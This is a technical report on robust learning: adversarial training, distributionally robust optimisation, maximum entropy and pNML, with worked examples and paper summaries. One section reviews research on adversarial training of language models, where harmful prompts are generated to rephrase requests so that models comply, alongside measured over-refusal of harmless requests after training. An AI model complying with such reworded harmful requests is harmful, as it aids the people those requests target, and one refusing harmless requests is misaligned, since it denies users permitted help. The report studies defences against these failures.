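Take logistic regression with weights (2, −1), an input (1, 0.5) and the label +1. The log-odds are 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.201 nats. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.2, the worst change lowers the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The input becomes (0.8, 0.7), the log-odds fall to 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.341 nats.

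For a linear model, the inner step therefore has an exact solution. The worst change of up to ε per coordinate lowers the log-odds of the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Adversarial training acts as a penalty on that sum. One outer step of size 1 on this example moves the weights to (2.23, −0.80) and reduces the worst-case loss to 0.257.

Random changes of the same size do far less damage. If each coordinate moves by a uniformly random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, the average loss is 0.206. The gap widens with the number of coordinates, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel while those of worst-case changes all add up. For a photograph with 3,072 colour values and a linear model whose weights are all the same size, the worst-case change shifts the log-odds by 96 times the standard deviation of the shift from a random change.

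Robey and colleagues propose a milder objective that ignores a small fraction of the allowed changes, say the worst 1%, and minimises the highest loss among the rest. They prove that it needs no more data than ERM, and on CIFAR-10 it beat every baseline by six percentage points at withstanding 99% of random changes. In the photograph example, however, 99% of random changes lower the log-odds by no more than about 2.3 standard deviations. Withstanding those changes is useful if they come from a noisy camera, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for the worst one.

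### Why robust learning needs more data

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5, and the learner does not know which class has the positive mean for any given coordinate. A classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weight vector is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, the same classifier fails on nearly every input. A classifier that uses the average of four examples still fails on about 70% of inputs, and one that uses the average of ten fails on fewer than 1%.

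The weights from one example are mostly noise. This noise averages out over the 10,000 coordinates in the ordinary score, but the damage from the worst-case change depends on the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise adds up.

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for Gaussian data of this kind, robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. Robey and colleagues note that the gap can be unlimited, because ERM can learn some model families from a finite sample even though no sample size guarantees a robust model. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this problem arises only if the learner must return a model from the family.

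### The robust optimum need not be p(y|x)

With unlimited data, ERM on log loss recovers p(y|x), but the adversarial objective may not. Suppose inputs A and B are equally common, p(1|A) = 0.9 and p(1|B) = 0.1, and an allowed change can turn either one into the other. The worst-case loss for an example with label 1 is then the loss at whichever input has the lower predicted probability q(1|x), and for an example with label 0 it is the loss at whichever has the higher. Any difference between the two predictions raises the worst-case loss, so the best model predicts the same probability at both inputs, which is 0.5 because half of all labels are 1.

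| Model | Ordinary log loss | Worst-case log loss |
|---|---|---|
| True conditional (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.325 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 at both inputs | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The robust optimum is the same model described in the section on checking, which had no calibration error but ignored a real difference between inputs. If A is nine times as common as B, the robust optimum predicts 0.82 for both, which is close to right for A but badly wrong for B.

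The discrepancy comes from keeping the original label after changing the input. If each altered input were scored against the true label probabilities at that input, p(y|x) would remain optimal, but nobody has labels for the altered inputs. The two objectives have the same optimum when p(y|x) is constant across all inputs connected by a chain of allowed changes.

In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues solve the general case for two classes and finitely many examples. They link two examples with different labels if an adversary could change both into the same input. The model's probabilities at that input add up to 1, so the worst-case probabilities of the two correct labels add up to at most 1. Minimising the average log loss under these constraints gives the lowest worst-case loss that any model could achieve.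 *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the approach to more classes, but for error rates instead of log loss.

For two CIFAR-10 classes with 5,000 training images each, Bhagoji and colleagues found no conflicts until the total change (the square root of the summed squared changes) reached about 4. The usual limit on that measure is 0.5, and changing every colour value by 8/255 gives only 1.74. At the usual limits, a sufficiently flexible network can therefore give each training image's label a probability close to 1 throughout that image's neighbourhood, so adversarial training doesn't prevent it from memorising a single sampled label for an ambiguous image. The full distribution may still contain conflicts that are absent from the sample. The lower bound rose as they added images, and in simulations with Gaussian data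 the sample understated the true bound by more in higher dimensions.

Where conflicts exist, training gets close to the robust optimum. One experiment used two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with a very large allowed change of 5.0. The lowest possible training loss was 0.401 nats, and ordinary adversarial training reached 0.451. Training on the optimum's probabilities as soft labels, with a minimum probability for the recorded class, reduced the loss to 0.419. These soft labels reflect the probabilities a model can maintain under attack, so they need not match how often people would choose each label for the picture.

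### Ambiguous images and the ceiling on robustness

An ambiguous image may well have neighbours with different labels, and no model can be robust there. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used the human judgements in CIFAR-10H to estimate how much this limits robustness. They define an image's label uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the recorded label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. The score is 0 when everyone chooses the recorded label. If 60% of people call a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog, it scores 0.8 when the recorded label is "cat" and 1.2 when it is "dog".

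Models were more likely to misclassify uncertain images. For the best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, the misclassified images had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over the whole test set was below 0.1.

Zhang and Evans then estimated a ceiling on robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. A model that misclassifies 8% of unaltered images can also be made to fail on any image that an allowed change turns into one of those misclassified images. The ceiling therefore depends on how tightly the misclassified images can cluster. If they can lie anywhere, the estimated ceiling is about 90% when each colour value may change by up to 8/255. Requiring them to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 lowers the estimate to about 82%. The best model at the time reached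 66%.

The 82% ceiling applies only to models with at least 8% ordinary errors, and it assumes that future models will err on images as uncertain as those that current models get wrong. It may also be too low, because the search for the most compact error region was approximate. A better search could only find a more compact region, which would raise the ceiling.

A second experiment suggests that ambiguity explains only a small part of the problem. Zhang and Evans let a model abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. By my arithmetic, the model had failed on about 85% of the rejected images, roughly twice its overall failure rate, but these made up only about 4% of all its failures. Most of the others were on images that people label with little disagreement.

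### Robust image classifiers in 2026

Progress on the standard image benchmarks has nearly stopped since 2024. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists that network first. The top CIFAR-100 entry dates from 2023.

The leaderboard does not report the accuracy of the same networks without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 robust models. The last column of the table gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy for models whose exact architecture has a published accuracy without adversarial training.

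| Data set | Change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy, top model | Robust accuracy, top model | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel took the baselines from published papers and model collections, which used different training recipes, so the drops in accuracy are approximate. They are also averages over models going back to 2018, and the newest models lose less accuracy.

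Measured robust accuracy depends on how hard the testers search for inputs that fool the model. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. That would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced the figure to 73.10%. Bunzel's comparison still ranks it first based on the higher figure. The ImageNet leader in the table also uses MeanSparse, and its score of 62.12% comes from the standard attacks, so it may be too high as well.

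Overlap between the classes seems unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, because Bhagoji and colleagues found no conflicts at these limits. A shortage of data is a better explanation. The leading CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, although the real training set has only 50,000 images. The leading CIFAR-100 model used 50 million synthetic images.

### Generated prompts for language models

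Language models have a similar weakness, in that a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when it is reworded. Adversarial training reduces this, but the trained models still fail on some ordinary wordings. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error. The training prompts may cover the real distribution of prompts poorly, and the inner search may miss the worst change to a given prompt. They argue that earlier methods improved the search but relied on a small, fixed set of prompts.

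Poor coverage is a form of estimation error, while a failed inner search has no counterpart in ERM.

The goal also differs from that of image classification, because there is no correct label to preserve. Training should make harmful responses improbable whatever the prompt, so it deliberately moves q(y|x) away from the distribution of text that people wrote. Hu and colleagues therefore draw a harmful response y first, then a prompt x from p(x|y), the distribution of prompts that lead to it. An ordinary language model predicts responses from prompts and offers no direct way to sample prompts given a response. A diffusion language model can do so because it learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, which justifies the extra effort of modelling x and y jointly here.

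Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection of test cases. For each behaviour, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B generated 1,000 prompts, and a judge model scored the responses of the model being trained. Hu and colleagues kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in all.

The inner step adjusts the embeddings, the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens inside the model, to make the harmful response more likely relative to a refusal. The outer step changes the model's parameters to make it less likely. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over ordinary conversations, limits side effects. The allowed set of embedding changes is practically unlimited, so the number of search steps (20 for Llama3-8B) determines how strong those changes are.

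### The total-variation bound

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let R be the expected worst-case loss when prompts come from the true p(x|y), and R_gen the same quantity when they come from the generator. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the distance between the true and generated prompt distributions is at most τ on average over harmful responses, then

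|R − R_gen| ≤ 2Mτ.

For a fixed response, switching from one prompt distribution to the other changes the average of a quantity between −M and M by at most 2M times the distance between the two distributions. Averaging over the responses gives the bound.

The bound is useful only if τ is small, which the paper assumes but does not measure. If a fifth of real harmful prompts were in languages that the generator never produces, τ would be at least 0.2 and the two risks could differ by 0.4M. The loss also contains log-probabilities, which have no lower limit, so it needs clipping to satisfy the other assumption. Hu and colleagues mention clipping as an option, but in their experiments removed the loss thresholds of the earlier method because doing so improved robustness.

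Filtering the prompts causes a bigger problem for the theorem. Even if the generator matched p(x|y) exactly, keeping only the most effective 1.6% of its prompts would produce a distribution at a distance of 0.984 from the true one. The bound would then be 1.97M, barely below the 2M that holds for any two distributions. The theorem also concerns averages over all possible prompts, but training used 16 per behaviour. The case for DAT therefore depends on the experimental results.

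### Robustness and harmless requests

Hu and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on 100 behaviours from a different collection, JailbreakBench. One attack used prompts generated by the same diffusion method as the training prompts. They measured compliance with harmless requests on XSTest, whose questions resemble harmful ones on the surface. The table gives the attacks' success rates against Llama3-8B.

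| Training | Generated prompts | Most successful other attack | At least one attack | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 100% | 0.660 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 13% | 88% | 0.464 |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 15% | 94% | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 92% | 56% | 94% | 0.672 |
| MixAT | 77% | 4% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Generated prompts without the inner step | 23% | 88% | 88% | 0.536 |
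| DAT | 32% | 8% | 36% | 0.464 |

After DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours, compared with 77% for MixAT, the best earlier method. With 100 behaviours, each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18% and 75%.

The price was a drop in compliance with harmless requests from 0.660 to 0.464. Continuous adversarial training, on which DAT builds, had the same compliance, so on this model the generated prompts did not add to the cost. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 0.748 to 0.464 with DAT and to 0.544 with continuous training alone. (Circuit breakers, a method that redirects the model's internal representations of harmful content, used XSTest in training, so its 0.672 is not comparable.)

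General knowledge declined much less. Llama3-8B scored 63.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU before DAT and 63.9% after. Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 4.6 on a set of easy science questions.

The two-input example may explain why the damage is concentrated in refusals. A harmless request that shares most of its wording with a harmful one needs a different answer, but training for the worst case pulls the predictions for similar inputs together. The KL penalty may not prevent this, because it averages over ordinary conversations, in which such requests are probably rare.

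### The ablations

Hu and colleagues tested each half of the method alone on Llama3-8B. Training on generated prompts without the inner step cut the success rate of generated prompts to 23%, but another attack still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. After continuous training on the original prompts, generated prompts succeeded on 88% of behaviours, and every other attack succeeded on at most 13%. This is good evidence that poor coverage and poor search are separate problems.

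Increasing the number of different generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%. In the main comparison, DAT's rate was 32%, also with 16 prompts, but those models complied with more harmless requests (0.464, against about 0.4 here), so the two figures come from different points on the trade-off between robustness and compliance.

A further test compared the 16 most effective of the 1,000 generated prompts with the 16 least effective. At equal compliance, the model resisted generated prompts on 78% of behaviours when trained on the effective prompts and 39% when trained on the ineffective ones. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. Hu and colleagues conclude that the generator must reproduce the real distribution of harmful prompts faithfully. But the ineffective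 prompts failed even against an undefended model, so training on them had little to correct. The result shows that effective prompts make better training data, which could be true even if they don't resemble what people write.

Finally, they varied the strength of the KL penalty and the number of inner steps. At every level of compliance, DAT resisted generated prompts better than continuous training or MixAT did. With compliance close to the original model's, it was still about as robust as the earlier methods.

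### Testing on the kind of prompt used in training

Three of these four comparisons measured robustness only against generated prompts, the kind DAT trains on. DAT's lead in the main table also comes from the column for generated prompts. The success rates of the other four attacks against Llama3-8B add up to 18% for DAT and 10% for MixAT. The share of behaviours on which at least one of those four attacks succeeded is therefore between 8% and 18% for DAT, and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the ranges are 5% to 8% for DAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT. Without the generated prompts, DAT would have no visible advantage over MixAT, but it would still have an advantage over continuous training on Qwen2.5-14B.

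The gain is still more than memorisation, because the test behaviours come from a different collection from the training ones. DAT learned to resist new prompts from the generator used in its training. Some evidence also suggests that these prompts expose weaknesses that models share. Prompts that the diffusion method found for Llama3-8B were more varied than those from two other attacks, and worked more often on five other models. A defence that fails against them has a real weakness, and every earlier method in the comparison failed against them on at least three-quarters of behaviours.

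The experiments leave open whether DAT helps with natural prompts from other sources. The paper begins with simple rewordings that defeat existing defences, but none of the five attacks tests them directly. The comparison with continuous training is also less controlled than it could be. Hu and colleagues say they tuned all settings on that baseline and transferred them to DAT, but the settings they list for Llama3-8B differ between the two methods in learning rate, batch size and the weight on preserving ordinary behaviour. A more informative test would use the same settings for both methods and compare them on rewordings written by people and absent from both methods' training data.

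## Minimax training over a set of distributions

Adversarial training changes each input separately, within fixed limits. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the whole distribution change instead. The analyst starts from the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each of the n training pairs a probability of 1/n, chooses an ambiguity set U of distributions around it, and solves

min over q of max over P in U of E_P[ −ln q(y|x) ].

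If U contains only P̂, minimax training is the same as ERM. *Minimax Learning for Remote Prediction* (Li, Wu et al., 2018) points out that ERM prevents overfitting by restricting the model family, whereas the minimax approach can allow any model but requires it to do well under every distribution in U.

### What the set contains

A KL ball of radius ρ contains every distribution P with KL(P ‖ P̂) ≤ ρ. A distribution that gives any probability to a pair outside the sample has infinite KL divergence from P̂, so the ball contains only reweighted versions of the sample, which give no probability to unseen inputs. The same is true of a ball in chi-squared divergence, which is n Σᵢ (Pᵢ − 1/n)². Sets built from known groups are more restricted still, because their distributions differ only in the weight of each group as a whole.

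A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with slightly altered inputs, because the Wasserstein distance is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. However, the ball provides no new information about p(y|x) at those inputs. Each moved input keeps its old label, as in adversarial training, unless the analyst also allows labels to change.

Unlike adversarial training, Wasserstein DRO limits the average distance that inputs move. In the logistic example from the previous section, with weights 2 and −1, changing both coordinates by 0.2 raised the log loss from 0.201 to 0.341. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 also allows moving a tiny share of the probability very far, where the loss rises by almost one nat for each unit of log-odds lost. The worst-case loss then approaches 0.201 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.801, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights. For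 logistic regression, Wasserstein DRO is therefore ERM with a penalty on the weights, and it takes no more computation. Neural networks have no such formula, so one searches for high-loss inputs by gradient steps, which takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

### The worst case over a KL ball

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on nine training pairs and 2.0 on the tenth. The mean is 0.29. A robust alternative averages only the worst fifth of the losses, which gives (2.0 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05. This is the highest mean loss over all reweightings in which no pair has a weight above 0.5, five times its original weight of 0.1.

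For a KL ball, finding the worst case seems to require a search over all n weights, but one number is enough. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on pair i, let τ be any positive number, and let Z be the average of exp(ℓᵢ/τ). The weights vᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ)/(nZ) add up to 1, and for any other weights P,

KL(P ‖ v) = KL(P ‖ P̂) + ln Z − E_P[ℓ]/τ.

The left-hand side is never negative. Rearranging gives E_P[ℓ] ≤ τ ln Z + τ KL(P ‖ P̂), which is at most τ ln Z + τρ inside the ball. Equality holds when P = v and v lies exactly on the edge of the ball. Lowering τ moves v further from P̂, so some τ achieves this, unless the ball is large enough to put all the weight on the highest loss. The result is the dual:

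max over the ball of E_P[ℓ] = min over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ ln [ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) ] }.

In training, one minimises the right-hand side over the model and τ together. The table shows the worst case for the ten losses.

| Radius ρ | Weight on the loss of 2.0 | Worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 2.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At a radius of 0.51, the best τ is 0.865 and the answer equals the average of the worst fifth of the losses. The two sets give the same answer here only because nine of the losses are equal.

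With chi-squared divergence and radius ρ, the worst-case expected loss is the mean loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses, as long as no weight would become negative. Here the mean is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.57, so a radius of 0.10 gives 0.29 + 0.316 × 0.57 = 0.47.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raise a serious objection to such sets. Their results cover f-divergences, which include KL and chi-squared.

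Suppose first that the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Since all errors have the same loss, they all get the same worst-case weight, and the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary one. With a KL radius of 0.10, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst-case rate of 26%, and 20% gives 40%. The classifier with the lower ordinary rate therefore also has the lower worst-case rate, unless both worst-case rates are 100%.

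In practice, people train on log loss or a similar substitute. Hu and colleagues prove that with an unrestricted model family and the true distribution in place of a sample, robust training still has a solution that classifies every input as the best ordinary classifier would. This is a statement about decisions, and the probabilities do change. Under log loss, exp(ℓ/τ) equals q^(−1/τ), so robust training at a given τ minimises the average of q(y|x)^(−1/τ). At each input, the minimiser is

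q(y|x) proportional to p(y|x)^(τ/(1+τ)).

This is temperature scaling of the true probabilities with an exponent below 1. At τ = 1, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and 0.70 becomes 0.60. The most likely class stays the same, but the model is underconfident everywhere. It therefore estimates p(y|x) less accurately than ERM does, unless the true distribution has shifted towards the less likely labels.

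The theorem is weaker for limited model families and finite samples: any point where robust training can stop is also a stopping point of ERM with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. Such a loss can change which inputs a limited model fits well, so the two classifiers may differ. Hu and colleagues conclude that the set of distributions is too flexible and that one should assume some structure in the shift.

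### Group DRO

Known groups provide such a structure. In group DRO, the training loss is the highest of the groups' average losses. In the best-known study, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work and examine what happens when a network can memorise its training set.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Training with this algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the error shrinks like 1/√T after T steps, but neural networks have no such guarantee. The algorithm needs a group label for every training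 example, but not for new inputs.

The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 photographs, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, the smallest group is 1,387 blond men among 162,770 portraits. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
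|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| With early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Networks trained to convergence classified nearly every training image correctly, so no group had a high training loss for group DRO to reduce. Byrd and Lipton found the same mechanism for importance weights. (Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement over ERM at convergence, which is consistent with the CelebA results but not with the 17-point gain on Waterbirds.) With a penalty or early stopping, the network can no longer fit every training image. ERM then fits the smallest group poorly, whereas group DRO fits it better and loses a little accuracy on the other groups. Average accuracy under group DRO was one to three points below ERM's in most of these comparisons.

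Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the gap is 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 nats for a group of 56 and 0.06 for a group of 1,000. The added term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

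Sampling all groups equally often is simpler and came close on the image datasets. After a wider search over settings, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, it reached 64.8%, below both plain ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). If the loss is convex, some fixed weights always give the same model as group DRO, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist.

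Later methods such as JTT do not need group labels on the training data, but JTT's good result on CelebA depended on having some group labels for tuning.

These experiments measure accuracy on tasks with fairly clear labels. Group DRO has a further problem when labels are ambiguous, because log loss includes the entropy of the labels. For the spam filter that must give every message the same probability, ERM sets that probability to 0.702. Group DRO sets it to 0.70, slightly further from the forged letters' 0.90, because the newsletters have the higher loss. Their loss of 0.611 nats is all entropy, so no model could reduce it.

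Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this. The filter would then predict 0.807, which leaves a KL divergence of 0.033 nats on both groups. But the lowest achievable loss is unknown on real data, and estimating it requires either repeated labels or a separate well-fitted model for each group.

### Choosing the radius

A small radius can account for sampling error. With a chi-squared radius of 3.84/n, the worst case is the mean loss plus 1.96 standard deviations divided by √n, which is the usual upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If 1,000 messages had losses in the same proportions as the ten above, this limit would be 0.325, compared with a mean of 0.29. The guarantee holds for a model chosen before seeing the sample, but a flexible model selected using that sample can do much worse than the limit.

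The true distribution is usually outside the KL ball. If most messages never repeat, the true distribution gives most of its probability to messages outside the sample, so its KL divergence from P̂ is infinite. The ball can still give a sensible bound on an average loss.

Hu and colleagues keep the radius fixed as the sample grows, because they want to cover a real change between training and use. The training sample doesn't determine how large that change will be. One can express the radius in more familiar terms, such as the effective sample size of the worst-case weights. With half of the weight on one of ten pairs, the effective sample size is 3.6. But deciding whether 3.6 is too low still requires some knowledge of the shift, or validation data that contains one.

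A larger radius also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, since a wrong label and a neglected kind of input both produce a high loss. At τ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1/q. If a model gives 99 correct labels a probability of 0.90 and one wrong label a probability of 0.01, the wrong label receives 48% of the total weight. Group weights are less vulnerable because one wrong label changes only its group's average, though a few wrong labels can still matter in a group of 56.

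Distributionally favourable optimisation minimises the best-case loss over the set instead of the worst-case loss. It reduces the weight of high-loss examples and so protects against wrong labels. With a KL penalty at τ = 1, however, it maximises the average probability of the recorded label, which is the linear score from the start of the report and encourages overconfidence. A label that looks wrong may be the less common answer to an ambiguous input.

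### Maximum entropy and worst-case log loss

The minimax approach can also estimate p(y|x) directly. Suppose we know only that between 70% and 97% of recipients mark a forged bank letter as spam. If the true figure is 70%, predicting 0.90 has an expected loss of 0.76 nats, while predicting 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.61 nats. The expected loss from predicting 0.70 is lower for every higher true figure. Predicting 0.70 minimises the worst-case expected loss, and it is also the distribution in the set with the highest entropy.

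Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that, under suitable conditions, the distribution that maximises entropy over a set is also the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss. For any P in the set, the lowest possible expected loss is the entropy of P, so the hardest P to predict is the one with the highest entropy. If the minimum and maximum can be exchanged, the best prediction against that P also has the lowest worst-case loss over the whole set. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) proves a general version of this exchange for convex, compact sets and a continuous loss that is linear in the distribution and convex in the prediction.

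Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, extend the argument to predictions that depend on x. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution that has the same p(x) as the sample and nearly the same average products of features and labels, within a margin ε. Among all possible conditional models, the one with the lowest worst-case log loss over this set is a logistic regression, and the margin becomes a penalty:

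average log loss on the sample + ε × (size of the weights).

At ε = 0, this is ordinary logistic regression. Suppose every forged letter has a single feature equal to 1, and recipients marked 90% of the sample as spam. With ε = 0.2, the set allows any spam rate of 0.70 or more, and the penalised regression predicts 0.70.

The result gives a reason to use logistic regression even when p(y|x) is not logistic, but it does not imply that the fitted probabilities are close to the true ones. For example, if p(1|x) is 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, and no feature distinguishes the halves, the minimax prediction is 0.5 everywhere.

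Fixing p(x) and matching only these averages takes as little computation as logistic regression. With more general sets, the number of variables can grow exponentially with the number of features. Farnia and Tse also bound the extra worst-case loss from using a sample, but the bound is loose. For two classes, ε = 0.1, features of length at most 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1.31 nats at 95% confidence, while a model that always predicts 0.5 has a total loss of 0.693 nats.

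Minimax training gives linear regression under squared error and a new linear classifier under classification error. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) develops such classifiers for general entropy functions, with performance guarantees. The worst-case loss computed in training is an upper bound on the true expected loss whenever the set contains the true distribution.

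### Uniform predictions where training data are scarce

Logistic regression can be very confident far from its training data because its log-odds keep growing linearly. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, avoid this by minimising the worst-case loss under the distribution of inputs in use, p′(x), instead of the training distribution p(x). They assume covariate shift and rely only on averages that are accurate under the training distribution. Unless the analyst adds further assumptions, their predictions for p(y|x) are otherwise as cautious as possible.

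The estimator follows from the maximum-entropy argument. Maximise the average entropy of q(y|x) under p′(x), while requiring the average of some features f(x, y) under p(x) to match the training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(y|x) proportional to exp[ (p(x)/p′(x)) × θ·f(x, y) ],

where the weights θ enforce the match. Suppose θ·f alone would give log-odds of 2, a probability of 0.88. If an input is ten times rarer in training than in use, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. If it never occurs in training, the prediction is uniform. Importance weighting uses the inverse ratio, so it counts a rare training input more heavily where this estimator makes the prediction less confident.

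The effect of the ratio depends on the features. If f has a separate entry for forged letters, matching the training average forces the model to predict 0.90 for them, however rare they are. But if each average may be off by 0.004, the estimate for forged letters can fall from 0.90 to 0.50, because they make up 1% of the training mail and 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. The estimate for newsletters can fall only from 0.70 to 0.696.

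The fit is a convex problem that takes about as much computation as logistic regression, but it also requires an estimate of p(x)/p′(x) at every input. With many features, most new inputs may be very rare in training, and the model then predicts close to 0.5 almost everywhere. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) acknowledges this loss of predictive power and proposes assuming that some features generalise better than others. A prediction of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs can receive it.

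### Predictive normalised maximum likelihood

Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, make no assumption about how the data arose. They hold the training pairs and the new input x fixed and take the worst case only over the missing label. Since no method can guarantee a low loss on an arbitrary label, they measure regret, the extra log loss over that of a reference learner they call a genie. The genie is given the label, but it must choose one model from the family and is not told which of the n + 1 pairs is the new one, so it uses the maximum-likelihood fit to all of them.

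Predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) minimises the worst-case regret. For each possible label y, add the pair (x, y) to the training data, refit the model, and record the probability r(y) that the new fit gives to y. The prediction is

q(y|x) = r(y) / Σ r(y′), with the sum over all possible labels y′.

The regret is ln Σ r(y′), whichever label occurs. Any other prediction must give some label a lower probability, and its regret would be higher if that label occurred.

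Suppose an input has three recorded labels, all of them 1. ERM gives the next 1 a probability of 1, so its loss is infinite if a 0 follows. pNML refits with each possible next label added. Adding a 1 gives 1 a probability of 4/4, and adding a 0 gives 0 a probability of 1/4. Normalising these gives 1 a probability of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the regret is ln 1.25 = 0.22 nats.

Add-one smoothing also gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. It agrees with pNML whenever the model can set its probabilities freely at each input. The regret for n labels of d kinds is then ln((n + d)/(n + 1)), which is the bound on excess loss that Mourtada and Gaïffas proved for add-one counts. Unlike add-one smoothing, pNML also applies to models without counts.

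The regret also helps distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. If logistic regression has plenty of data near x, adding one pair hardly changes the fit. The two refits might give their added labels probabilities of 0.90 and 0.11, so the prediction for the first label is 0.89 and the regret is 0.01 nats. Far from the data, a single pair can pull the fit towards either label. Refit probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 give a prediction of 0.51 and a regret of 0.62 nats. An ambiguous input with plenty of data nearby would also get a prediction near 0.5, but its regret would be near zero.

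The guarantee is only relative to the model family. If no model in the family fits well, the genie also does badly, so low regret doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. If a network can memorise any label, each refit gives the added label a probability near 1, so the prediction is nearly uniform and the regret is close to its maximum of ln d, even at familiar inputs. If several fits are equally good, the prediction depends on the training procedure. Fogel and Feder concede that the comparison with the genie may seem unfair, since only the learner knows which pair is new. They could give only upper bounds for a version that averages over all choices of the new pair.

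Predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) requires one refit per label for every new input, or 10 million refits for 10,000 images and 1,000 classes. *Deep pNML* (2019) proposes a scheme for deep networks. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies pNML to a single layer, where a matrix formula gives the effect of adding an example.

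### Combining the methods

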